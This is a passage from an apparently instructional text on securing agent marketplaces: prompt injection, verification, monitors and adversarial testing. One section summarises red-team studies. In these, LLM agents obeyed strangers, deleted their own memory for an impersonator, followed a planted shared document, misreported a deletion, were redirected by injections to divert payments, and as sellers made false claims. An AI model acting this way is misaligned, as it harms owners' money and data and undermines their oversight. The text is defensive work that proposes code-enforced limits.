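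Members that collude count as Byzantine, even if each only seeks a profit. Rational members must also value the service far more than it costs them, and must assume the worst about how Byzantine members will act. Above all, a trusted authority must control who joins. Aiyer and colleagues had in mind groups such as co-workers or students in a dormitory, and explicitly excluded systems that anyone may enter. If one owner could register four of the eleven companies, the guarantees would no longer hold.

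Companies that can check each other's membership could still use such a group to run a marketplace for sellers they don't know. The group would keep a reliable record of bids, payments and complaints, and no single company could add a bid of 71 after the deadline. But members could read the bids as they came in, so sellers should send them sealed. The group can only record what the carrier or the laboratory reports about the boards.

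## Protecting agents that run on language models

Deposits and penalties deter a seller whose program weighs its own gains, but they don't protect a buyer whose agent a stranger can redirect with a few sentences. This is a real risk when the agent runs on a large language model. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's personal agent, Muse, in a month and a half (CNA, October 2026). In December OpenAI opened its competing agents, Dots, to a cheaper subscription tier (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Both products can access users' emails, logins and calendars (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*).

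### How a statement becomes an order

An AgentSpeak agent handles tell and achieve messages by separate rules, so its programmer can accept a stranger's statements and refuse its orders. A language model has no such rules. Its input is a single sequence of tokens (fragments of words) containing the owner's instructions, the conversation so far, any tool results and whatever the seller wrote. The model uses the whole sequence to produce its next step, which may be a reply to the seller or a call to the company's payment service. The programmer can mark where the seller's text begins and ends, and developers train models not to follow instructions inside such marks, but a trained model may still follow them. If a seller writes "Payment is due before production starts", the buyer's agent might read this as the seller's terms, or it might treat it as an instruction and pay.

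Prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker puts text where the model expects information, such as a quote, a web page or a product description, and the model follows it as an instruction. The attacker needs no password or access to the agent's code. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a structural feature of these systems that developers cannot simply fix.

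Models can become better at resisting prompt injection, but this only lowers the chance that each attempt succeeds. If a model ignores 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 200 messages has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

Injection is only one way such an agent can fail its owner. It may accept a false claim, for example that the boards are in stock, while still acting in the buyer's interest. It may come under a stranger's control and pay, delete or disclose something for them. Or it may have correct information, follow only its owner's instructions, and still bargain badly. A perfect filter for injected instructions would prevent the loss of control, but the agent could still accept false claims or poor prices.

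### Agents that obeyed strangers

For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues set up six agents in early 2026 with the open-source framework OpenClaw. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to a chat server. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. The aim was to find out which failures can happen, so the study gives no failure rates.

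Many of the attacks were just requests. Two agents, Doug and Mira, listed files, moved them and ran commands for people who had no connection with their owner, as long as the request did not look harmful. An agent called Ash gave a list of 124 emails to a researcher who claimed to be in a hurry, then sent him the text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give out its owner's social security number, but then sent the whole email that contained it.

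One researcher impersonated the owner of an agent named Ash by changing his display name to the owner's. In the channel where he had already made suspicious requests, Ash compared his user ID with the earlier one and refused to obey. He then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the name. Ash deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and let him reassign administrative access. Several researchers had previously tried to impersonate the owner and failed.

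The attack with the clearest parallel in a market used a shared document. A researcher persuaded Ash to write a "constitution" for the chat server with him and to keep a link to it in its memory. He could still edit the document, so he later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in certain ways. Ash then tried to talk other agents into shutting down, and it removed people from the server after he added a list of banned members. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked, which let him influence that agent too. A buyer's agent that saves a link to a seller's terms and rereads them before each order has the same weakness. Ash's memory had nothing like Jason's source annotations to show that the rules came from a stranger.

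The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused to act on instructions hidden in encoded text or in an image, and rejected more than 14 variations of a fake administrator's command. Jarvis refused to edit stored emails directly, although it technically could. The failed attacks were often recognizable as attacks, unlike the successful ones, which mostly resembled ordinary conversation.

Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both have successors, which may obey strangers less often. But impersonation would remain a risk with any model as long as the surrounding software accepts a display name as proof that someone is the owner.

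In a market, an attacker can target money directly. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, in which some agents order meals or building work for customers and others sell for businesses. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers let some businesses include fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals or injected instructions in their descriptions.

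Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these manipulations. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, but in the restaurant market the stronger of two injections won the cheating business an average of 1.6 out of 3 possible payments. With GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, injections often diverted all the payments. Fake awards and reviews also worked on the two small models.

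These results are more than a year old and probably exaggerate the danger for the best current models. They still matter to a company that runs its buying agent on a small model to save money.

### Vague answers and false ones

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) studies how agents mislead one another in 1,100 games of a text version of *Among Us*. Most players are crewmates with tasks to finish, and a few are secretly impostors who try to kill them. When somebody finds a body, the players discuss it and vote on whom to eject. Each game had four to eight players, all running on Llama 3.2. Milkowski and Weninger used Gemini to sort 34,882 utterances into the types of speech act that Searle and Austin described.

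They classified 98% of the utterances as directives, which are meant to get the hearer to do something, such as check a certain room. Statements of fact made up 1.7% of what impostors said and 0.5% of what crewmates said. A filter that admitted statements and dropped requests, as the one for the Jason buyer does, would have blocked nearly everything the players said. Programmers therefore cannot recover the old separation between tell and achieve just by classifying a model's sentences.

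The exact percentage of directives is less certain than it looks. Milkowski and Weninger ran the classifier three times, and all three runs gave the same label to only 40.9% of utterances. If each run had labelled 98% of utterances as directives, all three would have agreed on at least 94%, so the reported percentage of directives must depend on how they combined the runs.

Their labels for deception were more consistent, with 87.2% identical in all three runs. Of the deceptive utterances, 91.2% were equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language, and 2.2% were outright falsehoods. Agents equivocated more in games with more ejections, but no type of deception reliably helped the impostors win. Instead of claiming to have 500 boards, a seller's agent that behaved like this would write "supply should not be a problem", which the buyer could not later prove false.

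Llama 3.2 is an old model, and newer models have made many false claims in trading experiments. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market in which 100 agents traded goods for 30 days, then put a tested model in charge of 20 of the agents for another week. Under ordinary instructions, all five tested models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tried to promise the same item to several buyers. Every model did so more often when it had sales targets and deadlines.

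Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the deals that the tested sellers agreed to went through even though the item was missing or in worse condition than advertised. When the researchers told the sellers to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33.4%, and to 55.5% for GPT-5.4. Average simulated earnings also rose from $20 to $33 a week, mostly because the sellers sold items they never had.

Sellers may exaggerate even when nobody tells them to. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had agents write descriptions of real tools that retrieve data from Amazon or Instagram, with ten tools competing on each platform. Each seller's agent saw an example of its tool's output and was told only to get the tool chosen more often. Buyers' agents ran on Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and chose from the descriptions alone. The researchers had already run every tool on every target, so they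 knew which ones could answer each question.

Sellers on all five tested models claimed more over time, but with four of the models, buyers still found tools that worked. With sellers on Gemini 3.8 Flash, the final Amazon descriptions contained an average of 4.7 claims that the seller's own evidence contradicted, compared with at most 0.8 for the other models. These sellers also copied one another's wording until buyers could no longer tell the tools apart and chose by position in the list. The buyers' success rate fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, where a random choice would have succeeded 28% of the time, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram.

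These buyers ran on much newer models than those in *Magentic Marketplace*, and nobody had taken control of them. The descriptions no longer contained the information the buyers needed. The experiment was harsher than most real markets because the researchers hid prices, sellers' names and usage figures. In a real market, a circuit-board buyer could also ask for a sample or a laboratory report, or look up the seller's past deliveries, none of which depends on how well the seller's agent writes.

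### Poor bargains that owners do not notice

In *Magentic Marketplace*, buyers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received. They chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever chose the third. GPT-4.1, the least biased model, chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time when hiring contractors. If a seller's agent offers the circuit boards for 115 within a second and seller A offers them for 88 a minute later, a buyer that accepts the first offer pays 27 too much.

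Some agents did worse when given more choices. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate what it can do.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test with real goods that the company ran in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then traded for them in a chat channel without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel versions of the market, the company secretly gave some people agents that ran on the strong model Claude Opus 4.5 and others agents that ran on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

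The same items sold for $2.68 more on average when Opus was the seller and $2.45 less when it was the buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, and Opus sold the same one to the same buyer for $65. Telling agents to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on the outcome.

The people with worse agents did not notice the disadvantage. Participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred their Haiku results.

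The models in both experiments are old, and rerunning them with current models might give very different figures. The gap between strong and weak agents is more likely to persist, because some owners will always pay for better models than others.

The programmer can use ordinary code to reduce a language model's tendency to favor the first offer it receives. The contract net plan for the Jason buyer already collects bids until a deadline. If a language model makes the choice, the code should show it all the valid bids together in random order. When only price and delivery time matter, the code can pick the winner itself.

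### Limits that the model cannot change

A spending limit written in the model's instructions may fail because other text the model reads can outweigh it. In tests by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale, nine of ten frontier models bypassed their users' policies to lift spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). The limit should instead be in code that the model cannot edit, such as a payment company's check of a mandate under the Agent Payments Protocol. That code will reject a payment of 121 against a limit of 120, whatever messages the seller sends.

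The same applies to the state of a transaction. The market in *BazaarBench* does not reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer, because its designers wanted to imitate markets where people arrange sales by message. The models had to track their own promises, and all of them tried to promise some items twice. A protocol adapter or a simple stock counter would block the second promise. Wang and colleagues did not run the same agents with such a counter, so the argument for adding one is based on how the code works and not on a measured improvement.

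Besides the amount, the code must check who receives the money, for which order, and whether the goods have arrived.

The impostor in *Agents of Chaos* could do so much damage because the agent Ash had permission to delete its own instructions. A programmer can make the instruction files read-only and give each model only the tools it needs for its task. For example, the model that reads sellers' messages does not need access to payments. Ordinary code should identify the owner by a fixed user ID or, better, a cryptographic key, before the model sees the message.

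Secrets need the same treatment. Jarvis protected a number when somebody asked for it directly but released it when the request took a different form. If the negotiating model knows that the buyer would pay up to 120, a seller may get the model to reveal this. The programmer can keep the figure in code that only accepts or rejects each price. A patient seller could still work out the limit from repeated rejections, so the code should allow each seller only a few offers.

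Structured messages limit what an agent can do after a stranger has influenced it, but they do not prevent the influence. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a business sends an order proposal with set fields for the items and prices, and the customer's agent pays by giving the proposal's number, so the seller cannot use the conversation to change the amount. Prompt injections still diverted payments, because the model chose which proposal to accept.

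It also does not make sellers honest. The sellers in *BazaarBench* had to choose an item's condition from a fixed scale, and some overstated it. But a false entry in a field is easier to deal with than a vague sentence. If seller A must enter the number of boards in stock, the buyer can later compare that number with what the driver finds.

**Approval by the owner.** Bansal and colleagues suggest that people keep control of critical actions, and Anthropic says it does not think people should deploy agents to trade without sign-off, as its own agents did. However, the participants in *Project Deal* could not tell a good bargain from a bad one by looking at the deal alone. The buyer's purchasing manager would have the same difficulty unless the approval screen also showed the rival bids.

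The approval screen should take its facts from records, not from the agent's summary. An agent called Ash reported that it had deleted a confidential email, but it had only reset its own email program, and the message was still on the server. A manager who has to approve every message will soon stop reading them, so approval works best for a few expensive or irreversible steps, such as the first payment to a new supplier, an advance payment or a change of bank details.

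### Permissions that follow a trust score

Fixed permissions give a reliable supplier the same access as a newcomer. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proposes granting and revoking permissions automatically as an agent's trust score changes. The controller keeps five scores between 0 and 1 for each agent: factual reliability, behaviour, role, social accountability and institutional governance.

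Each score resembles the beta score for sellers, with older evidence fading and failures counting ω times as much as successes. If an agent passes a share ρ of its checks in the long run, its score settles at:

T = ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ))

With ω = 3, an agent that passes 90% of its checks scores only 0.75.

The controller then lowers each score if the agent does badly on another measure that the score depends on. Suppose an agent scores 0.95 for behaviour but 0.30 for factual reliability, and the strength of the link between them is 0.8. The effective score for behaviour is 0.95 × (1 − 0.8 × (1 − 0.30)), or about 0.42. An agent that is polite and cooperative but keeps getting facts wrong therefore ends up with low scores for both behaviour and factual reliability.

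Finally, the controller combines the five effective scores into an average that gives most influence to the lowest:

Φ = (Σ αT̃ᵖ)^(1/p), with p below 0

Here T̃ is an effective score and α is its weight. The agent gets a permission only if Φ reaches the threshold for that permission and each score the permission specifically requires reaches its own threshold. The controller repeats the calculation at every step, so the agent loses a permission if Φ or a required score falls below its threshold.

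Nipu and colleagues prove that if the score for factual reliability falls to δ, Φ cannot exceed κδ, however well the agent behaves. The factor κ is the smallest weight raised to the power 1/p. With five equal weights and p = −10, κ is about 1.17, so an agent with a reliability of 0.30 loses every permission whose threshold is above 0.35. With p = −1, κ is 5 and the bound is 1.5, which has no effect because no score exceeds 1, so only the separate threshold for reliability is certain to stop the agent.

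The proposal assumes that some check produces informative, if imperfect, evidence for each of the five scores. It also assumes that the designer knows how the scores depend on one another, with factual reliability underlying all the others, and that whoever deploys the system chooses sensible thresholds. The evidence so far is a numerical simulation of an agent that earns trust and then becomes unreliable while still behaving agreeably.

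The first assumption is hard to meet in an open market. A company can test its own agents with questions to which it knows the answers, but seller D does not have to take such a test or let anyone audit its records. The simulated attacker is also detectable because its answers get worse. A seller that earns trust on small orders to steal one large payment would show no such decline. Even an honest, highly trusted seller can pass on injected text if an attacker has taken over its agent. The buyer's programmer could therefore use a low score to reduce an agent's permissions, but should not use a high score to raise them above the fixed limits.

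### A quote that asks for early payment

Suppose the purchasing manager tells the buyer's agent to order 500 boards for at most 120 and to pay on delivery. Seller D, a newcomer, offers them for 84 in 21 days. In a note in the same message, D falsely states that the buyer's finance department has agreed to pay new suppliers in full as soon as they send a quote. The table compares an unprotected agent that falls for the note with a protected one.

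| Stage | Unprotected buyer | Protected buyer |
|---|---|---|
| The message arrives | The model receives all of it, together with the manager's instructions | Code checks the signature, the invitation and the order number, and stores the price and delivery time |
| The agent reads the note | The model that reads the note can also make payments | A separate model with no tools or memory reads the note and fills in a form: "advance requested: 84" |
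| The agent considers the terms | The model takes the note for company policy | Code compares 84 with the most it may advance to a newcomer, 7.2, and rejects the request |
| The agent acts | The model calls the payment service, which pays because 84 is below 120 | Code offers D payment on delivery, and the payment service waits for the carrier's receipt |
| The next order | The model has saved the false policy in its memory and pays another newcomer early | The note has left no trace in the agent's instructions |

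A good current model might well detect the contradiction with the manager's instructions and refuse to pay. But the unprotected buyer depends on the model doing this every time. If the model fails once and D ships nothing, the buyer loses 84.

The protected buyer can tolerate a mistake by the separate model. If the note misleads that model too, the only effect is a wrongly filled-in form. The form might show no request for an advance from D, in which case the buyer pays on delivery as planned. It might instead show a request for 7, which is within the limit, and the buyer could lose that amount. The model cannot change the price, which comes from a signed field, or confirm that the boards have arrived, because the code accepts that confirmation only from the carrier.

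These protections do not show whether D's boards work or whether 84 is a good price. They can also interfere with honest business. Suppose D openly offers to charge 78 for payment in advance instead of 84 on delivery. The code should pass this offer to the manager, with a calculation of whether the discount is worth the risk. If p is the probability that D delivers, paying in advance gives the buyer an expected gain of 120p − 78, while paying on delivery gives 36p. The discount is worthwhile only if p is above 78/84, or about 0.93. Starting from the low score for newcomers, D would need more than 64 good deliveries in a row to reach that threshold.

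## Verifying your own agent and monitoring the others

In the last example, ordinary code kept a misled language model from paying seller D early, but a bug in that code could also lose the money. The buyer's programmer can examine this code before release but can't see the sellers' code, and can only check what their agents send once the market is running.

*Current Issues in Multi-Agent Systems Development*, by Bordini, Dastani and Winikoff, reports that in the mid-2000s developers debugged agent systems at best by tracing messages and inspecting the agents' internal states. These methods cover only the runs that a developer tries. A model checker explores every possible run of a small enough program and reports any run that breaks a stated rule.

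### Searching every run

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, describe a model checker for several BDI languages. Their tool, AJPF, extends Java PathFinder, which checks Java programs. A check has five steps:

1. The programmer loads the agent into an interpreter that keeps its beliefs, goals and intentions where the checker can read them.
2. The programmer writes the property as a formula about what the agent believes, wants or does over time.
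3. AJPF turns the formula into a small state machine that recognises runs in which the property fails.
4. The checker runs the program. Wherever more than one thing could happen next, it saves the state, follows one possibility and later comes back for the others. If it reaches a state it has seen before, it abandons that path.
5. The search ends with a run that breaks the property, or with no possibilities left, which proves the property.

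Suppose the programmer wants to prove that the buyer never pays without an accepted order. For seller B's bid of 84, the formula is:

□(A(buyer, pay(order42, seller_b, 84)) → B(buyer, awarded(order42, seller_b, 84)))

The square means "at every moment". A(buyer, …) is true if the action in brackets is the last one the buyer took, and B(buyer, …) is true if the statement follows from the buyer's beliefs. The formula includes the seller and the price because a buyer with an accepted order could still pay the wrong seller or the wrong amount.

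An earlier version of the buyer paid as soon as any agent reported a delivery. The search would find a run of that version in which B bids 84, reports a delivery while bidding is still open, and gets paid. The programmer can read this run step by step, make the award a condition of the payment plan, and repeat the search.

Dennis and colleagues tested AJPF on a simplified contract net in which the manager asks agents one at a time and accepts the first to volunteer. With three bidders and one task, checking each property meant exploring between 79 and 294 states, but the number of states grew exponentially as they added agents. AJPF was also slow, taking nine hours to check one property of two rubbish-collecting robots over 23,655 states, or about 1.4 seconds per state. An earlier system had translated the same robots into the input language of SPIN, another model checker, which searched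 333,413 states in 65 seconds.

AJPF is slower because it executes the agent's interpreter at every step, but it checks the code that the agent will run, so the programmer does not have to trust a translation. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives this as a reason to use AJPF with the agent language Gwendolen, adding that the check happens beforehand and so does not slow the agent down. The circuit-board buyer's plans are in Jason, and in 2011 AJPF's support for Jason was still only planned. If the programmer rewrites the plans in Gwendolen for the check but runs the Jason version in the market, the proof covers only the Gwendolen version.

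MABLE, which Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues (2006), in *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems*, present, takes the translation route. It is a language similar to C, with added beliefs, desires and intentions. The programmer writes claims next to the program, for example:

```
claim []((happens buyer paid = 1;)
         -> (believe buyer (awarded == 1)));
```

The claim is that whenever the buyer is about to record a payment, it believes it has awarded the order. The MABLE compiler translates the program and the claim for SPIN, which either confirms the claim or prints a run that contradicts it.

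Wooldridge and colleagues wrote a contract net with one manager and two bidders in about 250 lines. Checking each of two claims took about six minutes on a PC with a 500 MHz processor. The second claim was supposed to be that somebody eventually performs the task for a different reward from the one advertised. But the formula only requires the advertised reward, 5, to be below a variable called max_value at some point. The manager's code sets that variable to 65,535 before it processes any answer, so the formula is true even if both bidders accept the original reward.

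This kind of mistake is easy to make, and the checker cannot detect it because it has only the formula. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests translating formulas back into ordinary language, so that people without a background in logic can compare them with the requirements. The buyer's purchasing manager could make this comparison for the payment rule.

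### Treating strangers as arbitrary input

The buyer reacts to sellers, so checking the buyer requires something to take their place. A MABLE program cannot receive input from outside while it runs, because SPIN has to account for every state the system could reach. The programmer therefore writes an extra agent that supplies the input.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, use the agent's program to identify what information could reach it. The checker then tries every combination, so they don't have to guess how the outside world behaves. For the buyer, the check covers a seller sending any message the program can recognise, at any time, whether or not it is true or makes sense. A property that passes this check holds whether sellers are selfish, faulty, incompetent or malicious.

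If six different messages could each arrive or not arrive in one cycle of the buyer's program, there are 2⁶ = 64 possibilities per cycle and 64³ = 262,144 for three cycles, although many of them lead to the same state. Prices add even more possibilities because there is no limit to how many different prices a seller could send. The programmer can let the simulated sellers choose from a few prices, such as −5, 84, 88 and 130, but then has to argue separately that the code treats every other price like one of these.

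The same method works for a buyer that uses a language model to fill in forms. The checker can assume that the model may write anything in the form, because nobody can list everything that could cause a mistake. If the payment rule holds under that assumption, it holds whatever the model writes.

The proof depends on how the buyer stores its award. If a seller's message could create a belief recording the award, the formula would still be true when the buyer paid for an order it never placed. The buyer must therefore store the award in a record that only its own plans can create.

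Properties about an agent's beliefs can also be true for the wrong reason. For example, a buyer that never inspects its boards will never pay for boards it believes to be faulty, because it never forms that belief.

No such check can prove that the boards arrive, because the checker would find a run in which the seller takes the order and sends nothing. The proof would succeed if the programmer assumed that a paid seller always ships and that the carrier never loses a crate, but those assumptions are what the buyer wanted to verify. As Dennis and colleagues explain, their guarantees cover an agent's decisions, not the effects of those decisions on the world.

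The programmer can instead prove a weaker property, that after paying, the buyer eventually either records a delivery or claims a refund. The proof assumes only that the buyer's clock keeps running and that its program gets enough processing time, and the buyer's own company can ensure both.

### Why nobody can check the whole market

In one 2011 test of the model checker AJPF, three bidders in an auction could afford 100, 150 and 200, and the first two pooled their money to bid 250. Dennis and colleagues set out to verify that this coalition wins. They could do this because the model contained the code of all three bidders and the auctioneer. If an outsider can join and bid 260, the result no longer holds, and the checker would need the outsider's code to determine what happens instead.

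Dennis and colleagues suggest proving a property of each agent separately and combining the results by logic, but each proof still requires that agent's code. For example, if seller A ships whenever it receives a payment, and the buyer pays whenever it awards an order, then every award leads to a shipment. The buyer's programmer can prove the part about the buyer, but only seller A's owner has the code needed to prove the part about seller A.

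*Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2019) covers systems that agents can join and leave at any moment. Its example is a tunnel that any number of trains may approach, with a controller that must let in only one at a time. The paper proves that verifying such systems is undecidable in general and identifies a more limited class that an algorithm can check. However, all the trains follow the same known program. The method can be extended to several kinds of agent, as long as the designer knows how each kind behaves. It would suit a marketplace that supplies the selling software but doesn't know how many sellers will use it. It cannot cover a train that ignores the signal or a seller that runs its own code.

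### Comparing messages with a specification

A runtime monitor can compare the messages it observes in the market with a specification. Venkatraman and Singh, in *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols*, point out that this works even if sellers keep their designs secret. Monitoring can prove from a single bad run that an agent does not follow the protocol, but it cannot prove that the agent would comply in other circumstances, however many good runs are observed.

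Some monitors use trace expressions, a notation that researchers first devised for checking agents' interactions at run time, as Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2016) explain in *Comparing Trace Expressions and Linear Temporal Logic for Runtime Verification*. A simplified expression for one order might be:

offer(p) : accept(p) : (payment(p) | shipment)

The colon means "followed by", and the bar means that both events happen, in either order. The monitor stores the part of the expression that it has not yet matched. After an offer at 88, this is accept(88) : (payment(88) | shipment). If the next message is accept(88), the monitor removes it from the expression and waits for the payment and the shipment. If accept(84) arrives instead, it doesn't match anything in the expression, and the monitor reports a violation.

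The monitor needs to remember the price because it is unknown when the specification is written. *Parametric Runtime Verification of Multiagent Systems* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi) deals with such values, which may also include the agents' names.

SCIFF, a framework from a European research project, uses rules about events instead of one expression for the whole conversation. Chesani (2007) describes its three main elements. H(event, time) means that an event happened, E(event, time) that the monitor expects it to happen, and EN(event, time) that the monitor expects it not to happen. Seller A's promise to ship by day five if the buyer pays by day three could become this rule:

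H(payment(order42), Tp) ∧ Tp ≤ 3 → E(shipment(order42), Ts) ∧ Ts ≤ 5

If the monitor detects the payment on day two, it creates an expectation of a shipment by day five. A shipment on day four fulfils the expectation, as does one on day one, because expectations may refer to the past. If there has been no shipment by the end of day five, the monitor reports a violation.

*A demonstration of SOCS-SI* (Alberti, Chesani and colleagues, 2004) applies SCIFF to a sealed-bid auction specified by four rules. One forbids the auctioneer from telling a bidder that it has lost after telling it that it has won. The auctioneer must also notify everyone by a deadline, and the tool reports a breach as soon as the deadline passes without a notification.

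SCIFF accepts any message that no rule forbids, while the trace expression above rejects any message it does not list. If seller A sends an unplanned warning that snow may delay the carrier, the SCIFF monitor ignores it, but the trace expression monitor reports a violation. Chesani argues that strict rules suit protocols such as TCP, where most implementations reset the connection after an unexpected message, but that this reaction may be too strong for business between independent companies. The buyer's programmer could use strict rules for bids and payments and allow extra messages elsewhere.

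Monitors can also support a proof by checking its assumptions while the system runs. If the proof about the buyer assumes that the carrier signs every receipt, a monitor can watch for an unsigned receipt and stop further payments if it finds one. *An Unexpected Journey* (Ferrando, 2019) proposes combining model checking with runtime monitors in this way.

### What a monitor misses

The buyer's monitor has access only to the buyer's messages. It could not detect seller A telling the carrier that the buyer had cancelled, or sellers A and B agreeing on a price by telephone. Sending every message through one central monitor would reveal the false cancellation, but not the telephone call. Venkatraman and Singh reject this solution because it takes away many of the advantages of a distributed system. They prefer to let each participant check its own record, and let several participants pool their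 records when one is not enough. Their method orders events using counters that agents attach to messages, and it assumes that nobody forges the counters, although a dishonest seller might.

Gaps in the record also make a missing message hard to interpret. Suppose 5% of sellers fail to ship, and the monitor misses 10% of the shipping notices sent by the rest. When no notice appears, the chance that the seller failed to ship is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10), or about 34%. Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2022), in *Mind the Gap!*, extend trace expressions to estimate probabilities of this kind. *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (2016) uses SCIFF to check whether a log could comply if some events went unrecorded. If it could, the seller may be innocent, but the buyer would still have to investigate.

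A monitor also fails to detect false content. As with commitments, a shipment notice for an empty crate counts as a shipment unless evidence from another source, such as the weight reported by the carrier, contradicts it.

While further events are possible, a monitor cannot conclude that a promise without a deadline has been broken, even if it sees everything and every message is true. If the designer leaves out "Ts ≤ 5", seller A can always say it will ship tomorrow, and the expectation stays pending. Permanent prohibitions have the opposite problem. If seller A promises never to show the buyer's circuit design to a competitor, the monitor may find a breach but can never confirm that seller A has kept the promise.

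### Blocking forbidden messages or punishing them

By the time a monitor reports a breach, the damage may be irreversible. Some systems therefore stop forbidden messages before they reach anyone.

An electronic institution does this with software placed between the agents. Its designer divides the activity into scenes, such as registration, bidding and payment, and specifies which agents may send which messages in each. In AMELI, a platform for running such institutions, every outside agent communicates through a program called a governor. If seller C won the order with a bid of 65 and then demanded 110, its governor would block the demand because the scene does not allow such a message.

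Law-governed interaction, which Naftaly Minsky developed at Rutgers University, spreads this job over many programs called controllers. Each agent sends and receives messages through a controller, which applies a shared set of rules called the law. The controller may pass on, change or drop a message in either direction, and it can keep a record for later decisions. For example, the controller of the buyer's agent could start with a budget of 120, subtract each payment and block any payment that exceeds the remainder.

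A controller decides using only its own agent's messages and record, so there is no central server to slow down the market or fail. However, the law can only include rules that a controller can check from that information. Seller A's controller can stop A from bidding twice, but it cannot tell whether A's bid is the lowest. An owner can still bid twice by registering two agents, because each agent has its own controller.

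A governor or controller can block actions, but it cannot make seller C ship. It also cannot stop seller C's owner from telephoning the purchasing manager to demand 110 while seller C follows the rules online. The software can only prepare for an action that never happens, for example by keeping the payment in escrow until a receipt arrives.

Blocking can also suppress useful messages. Suppose a machine breaks down and seller A tries to report that the boards will be two days late. If the scene allows only "shipped" and "cancelled", the buyer receives nothing, assumes the boards aren't coming and orders a second batch elsewhere.

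A normative system lets agents break rules but attaches consequences to violations. Seller A can report the delay, deliver on day seven and pay a fee, which may suit both sides better than a cancelled order. A monitor detects the breach and the system applies a penalty, such as the loss of a deposit, a bad rating or exclusion. Exclusion is weak where agents can easily return under new names, and a fine has to meet the same condition as a deposit.

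| Approach | Flexibility | Central control | Trust in the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic institution | Agents can do only what the designer foresaw | High: the operator admits agents and runs the scenes | The operator can read, delay or drop any bid |
| Law-governed interaction | Agents can do only what the law allows, and the law can use only what one controller knows | Lower: the controllers are separate, but everyone must adopt the same law | Each party must trust whoever runs the other party's controller |
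| Normative system | Agents can break a rule and accept the penalty | Agents can exchange messages directly, but someone must judge breaches and collect penalties | The judge must weigh evidence fairly, and whoever holds the deposits must not keep them |

The buyer can use different approaches for different actions. Blocking makes sense for the buyer's own irreversible actions, such as making payments and revealing its price limit, because it controls the software that carries them out. It cannot control the sellers' deliveries, so it has to rely on deadlines and penalties for those.

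### Testing the buyer with bad partners

Before the buyer's agent trades with real money, the programmer should run the finished program against simulated sellers that misbehave, because a proof covers only a model of the program and a monitor runs only once real money is at stake. As in the students' trading game, well-behaved partners would not expose missing checks.

The test needs a simulated clock, so that a 28-day delivery takes seconds, and a payment service that records transfers without making them. Each case below also includes honest sellers unless otherwise stated.

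| Partner | What it does | The buyer passes if | A pass does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Ignores the call for proposals; in other runs, goes silent after the award or the payment | It closes bidding after 60 seconds and uses the other bids. After an award, it acts at the deadline by claiming a refund or alerting the manager | That the refund will arrive, or that the seller and not the network was at fault |
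| Impersonator | Sends a bid of 119 under seller B's name, signed with a different key | The forged bid leaves no trace in its records, and B's real bid of 84 counts | That nobody has stolen B's key, or that B and C have different owners |
| Out of order | Sends a bid before the call, or an invoice before the award | It pays at most once, and only the awarded price to the awarded seller. It can still finish the purchase when the seller resends what it rejected | That it copes with sequences outside the test, such as several purchases at once |
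| Late | Bids after 61 seconds; in another run, ships on day six instead of day five | It rejects the bid. It records the late shipment as a breach and does not order a second batch while the first is on its way | That the seller or an arbiter will accept the time on the buyer's clock |
| Promise breaker | Wins with a bid of 65, then demands 110 just before delivery | It pays no more than 65 for the order, keeps the signed bid as evidence and passes the demand to the manager | That the buyer will get its boards |

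The Jason plans for the contract net, as written, would fail two of these tests. They would fail the silent-agent test if no seller bids, and they would fail the impersonator test.

The programmer can often test every order in which messages can arrive. If a normal purchase brings the buyer a bid, a shipment notice, a carrier's receipt and an invoice, there are only 24 orders to test. The best times to test for lateness are just before, at and just after each deadline, because that is where a programmer is most likely to have written "less than" instead of "at most".

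The programmer should also test the buyer against different versions of the promise breaker. One version could send a valid shipment notice and an empty crate. The buyer passes if the payment stays in escrow until somebody has inspected the boards.

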